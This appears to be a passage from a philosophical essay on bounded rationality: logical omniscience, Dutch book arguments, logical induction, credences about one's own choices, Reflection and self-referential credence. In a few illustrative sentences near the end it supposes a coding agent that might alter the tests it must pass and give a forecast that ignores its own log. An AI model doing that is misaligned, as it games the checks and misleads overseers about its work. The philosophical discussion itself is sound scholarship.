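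Both standards therefore demand logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and aware of every logical consequence. Conditionalization doesn't help a person meet this demand. Suppose she knows what program a computer is running but not what it will output. If she doesn't know the input, she can learn it by observation. If she knows the input but hasn't worked through the program, she has nothing to observe and needs to do the reasoning, which an ideal Bayesian would already have done.

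### Hacking and Garber

In 1967, Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the time and effort that thinking takes. That year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" personal probability. On his account, a claim is possible for a person unless she knows it is false, and she needn't know everything that follows from what she knows. She must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it. Her credence that one or the other of two claims is true must equal the sum of her credences in each only if she knows the claims exclude each other.

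This weakens the Dutch book theorem. A guaranteed loss now counts against a reasoner only if the bettor could have found the bets using logical facts that she also knows. Her credences of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits pass this test. They still have to sum to 1, because she knows that exactly one digit is right.

Hacking's test is too lenient. It permits a man to be more confident of "rain and wind" than of "rain" if he has never noticed that the first entails the second. It also permits someone to give 0.99 to the digit being a 7, for no reason, and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other nine. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that such proposals relax the laws until somebody finds a proof, but don't specify what credences to have in the meantime.

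Daniel Garber wanted to explain how learning a logical fact can support a theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift, physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so conditionalizing on it could not have changed their credences. In 1983, Garber suggested that they had instead learned that the theory entails the shift.

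He added sentences of the form "T entails E" to the language and let people believe them to any degree, as they can with "it will rain". He required only that someone who is certain of T, and certain that T entails E, is also certain of E, with a matching rule for lower credences. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in the theory. Her credence that the theory entails the shift is 0.6 given that the theory is true, and 0.1 given that it is false. Her overall credence in the entailment is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.2. When she finds the derivation, her credence in the theory rises to 0.12 / 0.2, or 0.6.

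In Garber's system, worlds where the theory doesn't entail the shift still count as possible. A colleague who already has the derivation can win money from her, but not with a Dutch book. The theorem is otherwise unchanged, so she must still be certain of every truth of propositional logic, however long. The new sentences also carry very little of their intended meaning, so she can be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, but doubt that A entails C.

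### Which worlds count?

Hacking and Garber both treat some logically impossible situations as possible. A more direct approach is to expand the list of worlds to include any the agent can't yet rule out. The Dutch book theorem still holds, because its geometric proof works for any list of worlds. Credences avoid a sure loss exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values at the worlds on the list.

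The result therefore depends on who chooses the list. Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, describes several choices. If the worlds are the metaphysically possible ones, "George Orwell is Eric Blair" is true in all of them, and anyone less than certain of it is open to a Dutch book. But it isn't irrational not to know a pen name. If the list contains only the actual world, anyone who isn't certain of every truth is open to a Dutch book. Widening the list has the opposite effect:

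| Worlds on the list | 0.1 in each possible digit | 0.3 in "rain" and 0.4 in "rain and wind" |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that logic and arithmetic allow | Sure loss | Sure loss |
| Also those with a wrong digit of π | Safe | Sure loss |
| Every assignment of true and false | Safe | Safe |

With the third list, a person can give weight 0.1 to a "world" in which "rain and wind" is true but "rain" is false, 0.3 to one in which both are true, and 0.6 to one in which neither is. Her credences are then a weighted average, and no bettor can exploit them. The theorem requires only that credences lie between 0 and 1.

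A sensible list of worlds has to stop somewhere in between. Excluding only the worlds that break an obvious inference would still require reasoners to be omniscient, because every proof is a chain of obvious inferences. A world that settles every line of the calculation but has the wrong digit must get at least one line wrong, so excluding all such worlds leaves only those with the right digit.

Mahtani concludes that neither the Dutch book theorem nor the accuracy theorem can justify any principle of rationality. Anyone who chooses the worlds by asking which agents seem irrational has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove. She is right that the theorem doesn't determine which worlds to use, but there may be a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on whom we want to criticise, such as what an agent can compute.

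### The cost of checking

Even an agent who wants to find her own inconsistencies may not be able to. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites results from the 1980s and 1990s showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether credences over logically related propositions are coherent. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for solving every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

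Coherence is hard to check even in a simple case. Suppose someone gives credence 1 to each of a long list of formulas built with "and", "or" and "not". Her credences are coherent exactly when some world makes all the formulas true, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem. A positive answer is easier to verify. Coherent credences in n propositions are always a weighted average of the propositions' truth values in at most n + 1 worlds, so anyone who has found suitable worlds can show that the credences are coherent by listing those worlds and their weights.

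This result concerns the hardest cases, and many everyday sets of credences are easy to check. It also covers only propositional logic. In arithmetic, no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof, so no program can check coherence in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect probability estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability.

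Dragonevskiy therefore proposes a graded standard, in which a Dutch book counts against a reasoner only if it uses at most k propositions related by a rule from some fixed system of inference. With k = 2, a bettor can combine a claim with its negation. With k = 3, the bettor can also combine a conjunction with its two parts. For any fixed k, the time needed to check all the groups grows only as a power of the number of propositions. A hundred propositions form 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight worlds, while the full set has more than 10³⁰ worlds if the propositions are logically independent.

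A forecaster with credences of 0.7 in rain, 0.7 in wind and 0.3 in both is coherent on any two of these propositions but not on all three together. Some errors appear only in much larger groups. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets and at most one winner. Someone has credence 0.9995 that each ticket will lose and credence 1 that some ticket will win. If she buys a bet that pays 1 on each of these 1,001 propositions, at prices equal to her credences, she pays 1,000.5 and collects 1,000 whether or not a ticket wins. But if any one of these bets is removed, the rest are coherent, so no check on groups of a thousand or fewer will find the error.

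Partial checks are still worth making. Dragonevskiy extends the accuracy argument to each value of k by showing that moving to the nearest credences that pass the checks lowers squared error in every world, even if the result is still incoherent overall. He also proves that small departures from the rules add up along a chain of reasoning. If each step in a proof can lower confidence by at most 0.001, a reasoner who is certain of the premises may have a credence as low as 0.6 in a conclusion 400 steps later. She can therefore follow every obvious inference almost exactly and still be very unsure of the conclusion, which would be impossible if she had to follow each inference with full certainty.

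The number k limits how many propositions a bettor can combine, but not how hard it is to see how they are related. It also doesn't determine a credence for the digit of π, because any ten non-negative credences that sum to 1 pass the checks, including a set that assigns 0.99 to 7.

### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction instead limits the bettors' computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who posts a price each day for every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and must buy or sell bets at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process releases theorems. For example, by day n it may have released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

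Traders bet against her. Each trader is a program that places orders based on the prices so far. Its computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time), and its orders must change continuously with the prices. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value in each world that remains open. A world remains open if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem released so far true, so the set of open worlds shrinks as proofs arrive. An open world may still contain contradictions that deduction hasn't yet exposed.

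A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's net worth never falls below some fixed amount in any open world on any day, but can rise without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits her. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, describes such a trader as one with "finite risk tolerance" that earns unbounded profits.

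Suppose she always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys one bet on it every day. Until the proof appears on day t, the trader can lose at most what it has paid, about t/2. After that, every bet is worth 1 in all the open worlds, and the trader's profit grows by 0.5 a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that deduction never settles. Suppose it spends 5 on ten bets on A at 0.2 and ten on B at 0.3. Once "A or B" is proved, these bets are together worth at least 10 in every open world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

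This criterion is more lenient than de Finetti's because a logical inductor may take guaranteed losses for years, as long as no trader can win an unlimited amount from it.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The main result is that a program can meet the criterion, whatever deductive process it works with. The program sets prices by calculating how the traders would respond to them. Suppose first that there is only one trader. Consider a rule that raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. For instance, if the trader buys 0.3 − p bets on a sentence at price p, the price settles at 0.3, where the trader buys nothing.

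At such prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it can't gain in any world. The program searches for fractions close enough to those prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1.

There are infinitely many traders, so the program combines them into a single firm. It lists every polynomial-time trader and adds the kth to the firm on day k. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so the firm can never lose more than 2 in total. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would make unlimited profits. The firm would too, because it gets a fixed fraction of those profits and its other copies can lose at most 2 in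 total. But the program sets its prices so that the firm gains at most 1, so no trader can exploit them.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept rising and falling by a fixed amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If the limiting prices of two exclusive claims did not add up to the limiting price of their disjunction, a trader could repeat the usual Dutch book every day.

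Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself, because a program could become certain of every theorem by waiting for its proof. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" has a proof, which might take millions of days to appear. The price of that sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If it stayed below 0.9 for infinitely many of these sentences, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect the payout, and repeat the process with another.

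The day-n prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" must also add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows, even though nobody knows which is right. Here the reasoner learns to follow the addition law, which de Finetti imposed from the start.

A logical inductor learns frequencies when it finds no better way to predict. Suppose each claim in a sequence is that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the nth claim concerns a digit too far along for anyone to calculate by day n. If a tenth of these claims are true and traders have no efficient way to pick out a group in which 7s are more or less common, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this hard to predict, but if they are, a logical inductor ends up with the credence that seemed sensible for the woman at the beginning, whereas Hacking's test allowed 0.1 but didn't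 favour it over 0.99.

These results don't establish how long learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every sentence at 0 for the first million days and still qualify. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power, has poor bounds on how quickly its prices converge, and has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* also notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

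### Judging an agent by its own estimates

A reasoner usually wants credences to make choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can take 0.6 for certain or a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit and choose accordingly. Since the agent can't calculate it, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

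In their theory, the agent faces a series of choices, with no outside bettors. At each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over those tests, the total rewards fall further and further short of the promised total.

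Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a sure amount x, which varies, and a bet on a new, distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. The agent always receives x when it follows this recommendation, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, testing this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average, more than promised, so the agent's estimates must also be at least 0.5 in the limit.

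The agent must earn what it estimates, so its average reward must match the larger of x and 0.5. To do this, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of cases. It thus learns to treat an unpredictable digit as a fair coin without being given a rule to do so. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run whenever it can decline to bet.

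The theory considers only the reward from the present choice, not its effects on later ones, and it doesn't specify how long to think before choosing. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes a complete decision theory, which would account for the resources used in computation, as a goal not yet reached.

### Rational today, or only in the limit?

Both theories assess a method of forming credences over an endless series of questions. Ramsey's logic of truth also assessed habits, but an observer could judge those habits from a finite record. No finite record can show that a reasoner isn't a logical inductor, because the reasoner might make no further mistakes. The logical induction criterion therefore gives no grounds to object to someone who today assigns a credence of 0.99 to the 87,653rd digit being a 7.

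Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could do much better. They deny that there can be a general theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, or of what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One reason is that either a very short program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" immediately gives the right answer about the conjecture. If we judge programs only by their answer to that question, none can do better than one that is right by luck. Judging them on a long series of questions is one way to exclude luck.

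A defender could set finite limits instead, for example by requiring that no trader of a certain size wins more than a certain amount in the first thousand days. Such limits would let us criticise a reasoner today. But Mahtani could ask why the chosen limits separate rational agents from irrational ones. The same question applies to polynomial time, which Garrabrant and colleagues chose partly for mathematical convenience.

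The limit isn't a complete ideal either. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof from the axioms. A logical inductor becomes certain of every instance, but its credence in the conjecture converges to something below 1. No computable method of assigning credences can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every generalisation whose instances are all true. More thinking time also doesn't give an agent more memory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about is too small to store a complete and accurate description of that world, so it can't start with a list of possible worlds and rule them out one by one, as an ideal Bayesian does.

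These criteria are therefore best understood as conditions on learning. They rule out methods that never correct an error that an efficient bettor could keep exploiting, but they don't determine whether a particular credence is rational. To judge that, a limited reasoner has to rely on her evidence and the small checks she can carry out. Someone who assigns credence 0.99 to a digit being 7 and divides the rest among the other digits passes all the small checks. He goes wrong by ignoring the digits that people have already calculated, about a tenth of which are 7s.

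## Credences about one's own acts and one's own beliefs

The price a person will pay for a bet can reveal her credence only if buying the bet doesn't influence the outcome. Bets on rain or on a digit of π meet this condition, so the price she will pay depends on how likely she thinks the outcome is. But people also have credences about what they will do and think, and buying a bet on their own acts or beliefs can change the chance that the bet wins.

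Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 that it will send a report today and otherwise doesn't care whether it does. At a price of 0.3, it can profit from either side of a bet that pays 1 if it sends the report. If it buys the bet, it can send the report and gain 0.7. If it sells the bet, it can leave the report unsent and gain 0.3.

The agent still has a price at which it would as readily buy the bet as sell it, but that price measures how much it prefers one act to the other, not its credence. At a price of p, it gains 1 − p by buying the bet and sending the report, and p by selling the bet and not sending the report. These gains are equal at p = 0.5, whatever its credence was. If sending the report is worth 0.4 more to it than not sending it, the two options are equal at p = 0.7, where buying and sending brings 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and selling and not sending also brings 0.7.

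Replacing bets with penalties for error doesn't help. A credence of 0.3 in sending the report has a squared error of 0.49 if the agent sends it and 0.09 if it doesn't, so an agent that wants a low penalty has a reason not to send it.

### Choosing and predicting at the same time

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a person has no credences about the options she is choosing between, and he expected almost everyone to find such credences absurd. Isaac Levi came to the same conclusion, and his phrase for it, "deliberation crowds out prediction", became well known.

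*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) uses bets to argue against having credences about one's present options. Suppose an agent would rather send a report than not. It will then buy a bet on sending the report at any price below 1, because it is going to send it anyway. If its credence equals the highest price it will pay, it is certain that it will send the report. But Levi holds that an agent who is choosing must regard each option as a serious possibility, and it can't regard an option that way if it is certain it won't take it. Leaving the report unsent was therefore never an option, and the agent had nothing to choose. The same reasoning applies to every choice with a best option, so no rule of rational choice would ever exclude anything an agent could have done. Levi thinks this result makes such rules pointless, though he doesn't call it contradictory, and he gives up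 credences about present options to avoid it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that an agent's readiness to buy the bet and send the report together doesn't show what it would pay for the bet alone. He thinks that if offering a bet changes the chance of the event, this shows that credences and betting prices are less closely connected than they seemed, not that the credences don't exist. Levi answers that the bet stands alone only for somebody who isn't deciding, and he doesn't object to credences in that situation.

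Levi's argument has another weakness. If sending the report is worth only 0.4 more to the agent than not sending it, the agent will pay almost 1 for the bet, but it will also sell the same bet for 0.5 and then not send the report. The highest price the agent will pay is therefore not a fair price, and there is little reason to treat that price as a credence.

Levi and Spohn also argue, more simply, that credences are useful for calculating the expected values of options, and that this calculation doesn't use the credence that one will take an option. Levi calls such a credence "a useless epiphenomenon". That seems right about sending a report, but not about every choice. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) discusses Tereza, who meets Death in Damascus and hears that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city named in his appointment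 book, which reliably predicts where she will be. The more confident she becomes that she will flee, the more likely it is that Death will be in Aleppo, and the better it looks to stay.

If Tereza judges each option by what it would cause, she can't tell which is better without some idea of which she will take, because her credences about her own acts are evidence about where Death will be. In a model by Brian Skyrms, her credence that she will flee rises while fleeing looks better and falls while it looks worse. If fleeing has no drawback of its own, this credence settles at one half, and a small drawback makes it settle slightly lower. She remains undecided at that point, so her credences don't determine her choice. Joyce would let her use a chance device to decide.

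Ramsey had a different reason for excluding credences about present options. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) discusses at length a 1929 piece in which he wrote that a person deliberating about an act isn't trying to discover whether she will do it. Whether she does it is "something it is within our power to make true or false". She can have a credence in a result given the act without having a definite credence in the act, because whether she will act is "not an intellectual problem" for her. Ramsey made an exception for the future. Someone who has taken up a hard course of action can ask whether she will keep it up, but only by treating her future self as another person.

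Liu and Price compare Ramsey's method of measuring credences to a bank of switches. The person sets each switch by accepting or refusing a gamble, and an observer works out her credences from the settings. A gamble on how she will set one of the switches only adds a reward for setting it that way, so the method can't produce a credence about that switch. They also show that a different model can easily produce credences of this kind. Suppose a man carries a digital assistant that estimates what he will do from his dinner reservations and purchases. If we count the assistant's estimates as part of his opinions, he has credences about his present options.

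Joyce thinks that these credences exist and are merely hard to measure. On his account, part of making a decision is becoming confident that one will decide that way. As a woman comes to see that sending the report is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to send it, although she has learned nothing new about herself. Joyce says that this belief helps to make itself true, so her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will decide to send the report. Growing confident about the weather in the same way would be wishful thinking, because the belief would not affect the weather. He agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. He also thinks that someone who is deliberating is entitled to ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

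According to Liu and Price, Joyce and Ramsey hardly disagree. What Joyce calls a special kind of belief, Ramsey calls an intention, and both confine their claims to acts that are up for decision now. In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price explain this agreement by a feature of ordinary belief. A woman consults her memory to find out whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, but she looks out of the window to find out whether she believes that it is raining now. Similarly, one finds out what one is about to choose by choosing.

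Some of the disagreement here is substantive. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, maintains that the thesis is false and that much of decision theory and game theory is at stake. Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, shows why game theory is affected. Many models assign probabilities to complete descriptions of a game, including each player's own moves, and a defender of the thesis has to read these as an onlooker's probabilities rather than the player's. A similar problem arises outside games. If the agent lacks a credence that it will send the report, it also lacks one that the client will reply to the report tomorrow, because the laws of probability make the second credence depend on the first. But the agent may need the second credence now to decide whether to keep tomorrow free.

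An agent in the middle of a choice can have credences about its options, and they should still obey the laws of probability, because it will either send the report or not. But bets can't measure those credences. If Joyce is right, they also don't have to fit the evidence as closely as usual, but this applies only to the choice the agent is currently making. A coding agent that gives a forecast before it starts a task isn't yet choosing whether to alter the tests. Its log is therefore fully relevant to that forecast, and a credence of 0.01 fits the log as badly as before.

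### When an agent already knows its choice

Ramsey remarked that a credence in a result given an act does not require a credence in the act. This solves a problem he never mentioned. An agent that cares only about money may take one of two bills, a five or a ten. It ought to take the ten. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that can reason about itself as part of the world may come to know what it will do, which makes the choice surprisingly hard to justify.

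Suppose it is certain that it will take the ten. To compare its options, it needs the value of taking the five, which it calculates from conditional credences. Its credence that it will get $5, given that it takes the five, is

c(gets $5 and takes the five) / c(takes the five) = 0/0,

which has no value. The agent can't say what the alternative was worth, so it can't say why the ten was better.

If conditional credences are basic, as Ramsey held, the agent can have one without dividing one unconditional credence by another. But coherence then constrains it very little. Another agent might be certain that it will take the five, and also certain that it would get nothing if it took the ten. Given those beliefs, taking the five is the better choice. Any bet on what happens if it takes the ten is called off once it takes the five, so no bettor can profit from the mistake, and no experience can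 correct it. The objection to its belief has to come from the evidence, since a ten-dollar bill in plain view is excellent evidence that whoever takes it will have ten dollars. A reasoner that met the conditions of Oesterheld and colleagues would also discover the mistake over a long series of such choices, because it would have to keep testing a hypothesis that predicted $10 for taking the ten.

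In a version that uses proofs instead of credences, the agent chooses wrongly without making any false assumption. It is a program that knows its own code and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

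1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. P is then true. The agent takes the five and gets 5. It doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false.
3. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So there is a proof of P, and the agent takes the five.

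More time to think doesn't help, because the agent goes wrong once it has enough time to find the proof. Ramsey granted that "if I do p, q will result" can be read as "either I don't do p, or q", but added that this differs from an ordinary disjunction because the person can make one side of it true or false. The program ignores that difference. It reasons from its own refusal of the ten as it would from any other fact, and so "proves" that the ten is worthless.

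### Trusting one's later credences

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, known as Reflection, about what a person should think of her own future opinions. In the wording that *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) quotes, someone's present credence in A, on the supposition that her credence in A at some later time will be r, must itself be r. Writing c₀ for her credences now and c₁ for her credences later,

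c₀(A | c₁(A) = r) = r.

Someone who obeys Reflection treats her later self as an expert. Her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to have each one.

There is a Dutch book against anyone who breaks Reflection. Suppose a woman is about to take a medicine that makes some people too optimistic. She knows that a horse has an even chance of winning this afternoon's race, and she will learn nothing more about it before then. Her credence is 0.2 that the medicine will raise her credence in the horse's winning to 0.6. Conditional on that happening, her credence that the horse will win is still 0.5, because the medicine won't make the horse run faster, but Reflection requires it to be 0.6.

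The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures for a series of bets against a person who won't update by conditionalization, and the same figures work here. Let T be the proposition that her later credence in the horse will be 0.6. Before she takes the medicine, the bettor sells her a tenth of a bet on T for 0.02. He also buys from her, for 0.5, a bet on the horse that is called off if T is false. If T is true, he then sells her a bet on the horse at her new price of 0.6.

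| Her results | T false | T true, horse wins | T true, horse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a tenth of a bet on T for 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Sells the conditional bet for 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Later buys a bet on the horse for 0.6 | no bet | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The loss is the difference between 0.6 and 0.5, multiplied by her credence of 0.2 in T. The bettor does not need any information that she lacks.

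She could prevent the loss by raising her conditional credence to 0.6 today, but then the medicine would be distorting her judgement before she took it. Forgetting raises the same problem without a drug. Suppose a man is certain today that he had fish for supper, but knows that in a year his credence will be only 0.1. A bettor can sell him a bet that he had fish for 1 today and buy it back for 0.1 next year, so the man is sure to lose 0.9. It would be ridiculous for him to avoid this loss by doubting today that he had fish.

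The loss in both cases comes from a disagreement between two sets of credences, each of which can be coherent on its own day. Christensen, who criticised Reflection in 1991, compared this with a married couple. If a wife prices a bet at 0.5 and her husband prices it at 0.6, a bettor can buy it from her, sell it to him and take 0.1 from the household. Nobody concludes that spouses must have the same credences. Van Fraassen's best answer is that a person has a tie to her own future opinions that she doesn't have to anyone else's. He thought that stating an opinion was a little like making a promise, and a person undermines her promise if she says she doesn't expect to keep it. The comparison fits somebody who will go on forming her opinions responsibly, but not somebody whose opinions will change because of a drug or a fading memory.

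Lewis's argument for conditionalization uses the same kind of bets, so anyone who accepts it and rejects Reflection has to find a difference between the two arguments. R. A. Briggs argued in 2009 that the bets against someone who violates conditionalization reveal incoherence, while the bets against someone who violates Reflection may reveal only self-doubt, which is often justified. Mahtani suggested in 2014 that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money however we interpret the claims in it. The book against credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain passes this test, since it still guarantees a loss if "snow" replaces "rain". The book against the woman fails the test. If T meant that the Thames will freeze, T could be true while her later credence in the horse stayed at 0.5. The bettor couldn't then sell her the last bet at 0.6, and she might make money. Joel Pust objects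 that Mahtani's test also fails to support some very plausible requirements of coherence.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) makes the stronger claim that a person who violates Reflection isn't open to a sure loss at all. According to the paper, she only seems to be open to one because the Dutch book argument considers too narrow a range of betting situations.

Reflection does hold for a person who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. The coding agent has credence 0.6 in Pass and will soon learn whether it left the tests alone. It has credence 0.8 that its credence in Pass will rise to 0.75, and 0.2 that it will fall to 0. The average is 0.6, as Reflection requires, without the agent adopting any new principle. Simon Huttegger has also derived reflection principles from the aim of minimizing expected error. Reflection therefore describes what it means to trust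 a way of forming opinions. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on evidence about the medicine or the memory, and a person with good evidence against her future judgement should violate Reflection and accept that a bettor could exploit her.

Even an agent with excellent judgement can't follow Reflection in every case. Consider the sentence "tomorrow my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's credence is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a reasoner's credence in it conditional on that supposition ought to be 0, whereas Reflection requires 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor, a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit, learns a slightly looser kind of self-trust. Conditional on its later credence in an ordinary claim being above 0.95, its present credence in that claim is at least 0.95, even if it now thinks the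 claim unlikely. Its credence in the self-referential sentence is roughly 0.5 conditional on its later credence being extremely close to 0.5, but very low conditional on its later credence being exactly 0.5.

### A sentence about one's own credence

An agent can spoil any forecast of its behaviour by resolving to do the opposite. If it will send the report exactly when its credence that it will do so is below 0.5, every credence it might have is at least 0.5 from the truth. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares such cases with the halting problem. No program can work out, for every program, whether it eventually stops, because someone could build a program that checks the answer about itself and does the reverse. Similarly, no predictor can be perfect if an agent can always defy its predictions.

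The agent could escape by dropping its resolution. Michael Caie, in a paper of 2013 called *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence*, drew attention to cases that don't depend on any resolution. Call the following sentence L:

My credence in this sentence is below 0.5.

L is true if the agent's credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so a bettor who knows this credence, x, also knows whether L is true. If x is below 0.5, he buys a bet on L from her for x and she has to pay out 1, so she loses more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, he sells her the bet for x and she collects nothing, so she loses at least 0.5. Every coherent agent with a credence in L therefore loses to this bettor.

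This isn't a Dutch book, because the bettor wins only by knowing what her credence is, which logic doesn't settle. But she may know it too. If she is certain that her credence in L is 0.3, it follows that L is true, and coherence requires her to give L a credence of 1. If she is certain that her credence is 0.5 or 0.9, it follows that L is false, and coherence requires a credence of 0. She therefore can't be coherent and also know exactly what her credence in L is.

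Incoherent credences don't protect her from the bettor either, but they can limit her losses. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in L and 1 in its negation. L is then false, so she can lose 0.5 on a bet on L and nothing on a bet on its negation. If her credences were x and 1 − x, the bettor could win at least 0.5 on each bet, or at least 1 in total.

The comparison comes out the same way for accuracy. With credences of 0.5 in L and 1 in its negation, her squared error is 0.5² + 0², or 0.25. If she has coherent credences of x and 1 − x, there are two cases:

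- If x is 0.5 or more, L is false, and her error is x² + x², which is at least 0.5.
- If x is below 0.5, L is true, and her error is (1 − x)² + (1 − x)², which is more than 0.5.

The best coherent pair has twice the error of the incoherent one. But according to the accuracy argument for probabilism, some coherent credences are closer to the truth than hers in every world. Both calculations are correct because they rest on different assumptions about whether L keeps its truth value when her credences change.

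| Credences in L and its negation | Error if L is false | Error if L is true | Error she would actually have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second pair is the coherent pair nearest to the first, and it is more accurate by 0.125 whether L is true or false. But if she moved to it, her credence in L would fall to 0.25, L would become true, and her error would rise to 1.125.

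A defender of probabilism can object that the last column ranks credences by what would happen if the agent had them. One might choose a belief for its rewards that way, as in Pascal's wager, but an opinion is supposed to fit the facts rather than change them. This objection is strong against someone who would adopt a false belief today in order to have many true ones tomorrow. It is weaker here because one of the errors it relies on can't occur, since nobody can have credence 0.25 in L while L is false. The case therefore gives the agent no good reason to become incoherent, but it does leave the accuracy argument without force for this sentence, because that argument depends on comparing errors in worlds that her credences leave unchanged.

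In *Self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) replies to the betting argument by separating credences from bets, and suggests that in this case an agent shouldn't bet according to her credences. Rabinowicz said much the same about bets on one's own acts, because in both cases stating a price helps to settle the outcome. This reply defends coherence against the betting argument but not against the conflict with self-knowledge, which involves no bets.

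Others deny that she should have an exact credence in L. In an earlier paper, *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), Campbell-Moore adapts a method that Saul Kripke devised for sentences about their own truth, and assigns some sentences only a range of probabilities. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement. This fits with Keynes's view, since he did not assume that every proposition has a numerical probability on the evidence. But suspending judgement may not solve the problem. If it means having no credence in L, then it isn't the case that her credence in L is below 0.5, so L seems plainly false. Once she notices this, she has an excellent reason to give L a credence near 0, which would make it true.

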